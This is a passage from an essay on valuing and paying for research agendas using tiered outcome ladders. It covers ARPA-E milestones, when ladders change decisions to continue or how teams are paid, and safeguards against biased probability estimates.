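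Unpacking alone could explain that reversal. If it has doubled the probabilities of A's partial results, correcting for it leaves the two agendas tied. A funder should also be suspicious when one agenda has a detailed ladder and its rival has a single line, because the extra detail may account for the whole difference. The ladder should get more weight when the gap is large. If A's partial results were worth 20 units, A would still be well ahead after halving them.

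### When it changes a decision to continue

A ladder is more useful once the work has started, because researchers reach or miss the lower tiers first. ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, similarly sets technical milestones for its projects and reviews them regularly. Its programme directors can change a project's goals, budget or timetable, or end it early. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney used the agency's internal records to describe this practice in *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020).

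ARPA-E is good evidence that a public funder can act on graded progress without waiting for a final success or failure. It is weaker evidence for outcome ladders, because a milestone records whether a project is keeping to its plan, which is a poor guide to what the result would be worth if the project stopped there. A description of one agency also can't show whether the milestones led to better technology, because there is no comparable agency that worked without them.

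Goldstein and Kearney also studied how ARPA-E chooses projects. They found that its directors favoured proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer thought highly of them. That is a reasonable strategy when payoffs are heavy-tailed. It is also a reason not to simply average the judges' scores, which would hide the difference between a proposal everyone finds mediocre and one that a single expert finds brilliant.

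For agenda A, the value of continuing depends on what has happened so far. Once it has produced a tool, its chance of going on to a full solution is 1 in 26, and its chance of stopping at a limited guarantee is 5 in 26. Compared with keeping the tool and stopping, the remaining work is worth

(5/26) × 55 + (1/26) × 995 ≈ 49 units

The binary model gives 1,000 ÷ 26, or about 38 units. The two models lead to different funding decisions only if the remaining cost is between 38 and 49 units, so in most cases the ladder adds detail without changing the decision.

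Suppose someone proves that the approach can never produce a full solution. Under the binary model, the remaining work is worth nothing, so the funder stops. Under the ladder, the work still has a 20% chance of turning the tool into a limited guarantee, which would add 55 units. Continuing is therefore worth 11 units, and the funder should continue if the remaining work costs less than that. The ladder matters most when the original goal has failed and the funder has to decide whether the remaining work justifies its cost.

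### When it changes how to pay

A contract that paid only for a full solution would make little sense for agenda A. To cover the agenda's cost of 11 units on average, the contract would have to pay 11 ÷ 0.01 = 1,100 units, which is more than the solution is worth.

Paying for each tier solves that problem, but the funder can overpay for the lowest tier. Suppose the funder pays the same amount at each of the three thresholds. The team has a 26% chance of reaching the first, 6% of reaching the second and 1% of reaching the third, so payments of 33.3 units each would cover the cost on average. A team that reached only the first threshold would then earn 33.3 units for a tool worth 5.

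It would have a strong reason to choose safer work. If it could raise the chance of producing at least a tool from 26% to 36% by halving the chance of a full solution, its expected income would rise by about 3.2 units, while the agenda's value would fall by 4.2.

The funder can avoid this by paying a fixed share of the value that each tier adds. A share of 11/14 gives payments of about 4 units for a tool, 43 more for a guarantee and 739 more for a full solution. The expected total is still 11 units, but the team gains only from changes that also make the agenda more valuable. Few research groups could wait for such uncertain payments, so a funder would have to advance most of the money and use the tiers to decide when to release the next part. Even then, a funder that renews grants mainly for small, reliable results will get more of them.

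### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to fix the tiers before estimating probabilities and to use the same tiers for every agenda. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. By the same principle, an estimator who names four kinds of tool that research might produce should also name several ways it might produce nothing. Fixing the tiers early also makes it harder to redefine success later, a risk that ARIA's revised goals illustrate.

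Each tier needs a criterion that an outsider could check, such as "Two AI companies use the tool on a released model by the end of 2028." This criterion will miss some useful tools, but "a useful tool" leaves too much room for argument. If the criterion poorly matches what the funder cares about, the estimator should lower the tier's value to allow for results that meet the criterion without helping anyone.

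Estimators can also test their answers by dividing the outcomes in two ways. If they put the chance of at least a tool at 26% when asked a single question, but their answers to several narrower questions add up to 46%, neither figure is very trustworthy. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* examines a property of people's judgements that could help reduce the bias. In the simple model with a 10% pull towards 50%, separate yes-or-no questions about reaching each of the three thresholds would give 28.4%, 10.4% and 5.9% for agenda A. Subtracting neighbouring answers cancels the pull and gives 18% for a tool and 4.5% for a guarantee, close to the real beliefs of 20% and 5%. The top tier has no higher answer to subtract, so its estimate stays at 5.9% instead of 1%.

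Several people should make their estimates separately before they talk, and record how confident they are. An estimate from someone who wasn't in the discussion is also worth getting afterwards. Sempere's exercise took 20 to 40 hours for nine grants, so a check like this would cost little compared with a programme that costs millions.

The last safeguard is to compare the totals with what past programmes achieved. Suppose a funder gave 30 earlier agendas the same probabilities as agenda A, including a 26% chance of producing at least a tool. About eight should have done so. If only two or fewer did, the estimates were almost certainly too high, since the chance of so few is under 1%. The same record would provide very little evidence about the probability of full solutions. The chance that none of the 30 succeeded is 74% if each had a 1% chance and 97% if each had a 0.1% chance, so 30 failures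 would hardly distinguish an accurate forecast from one that is ten times too high.
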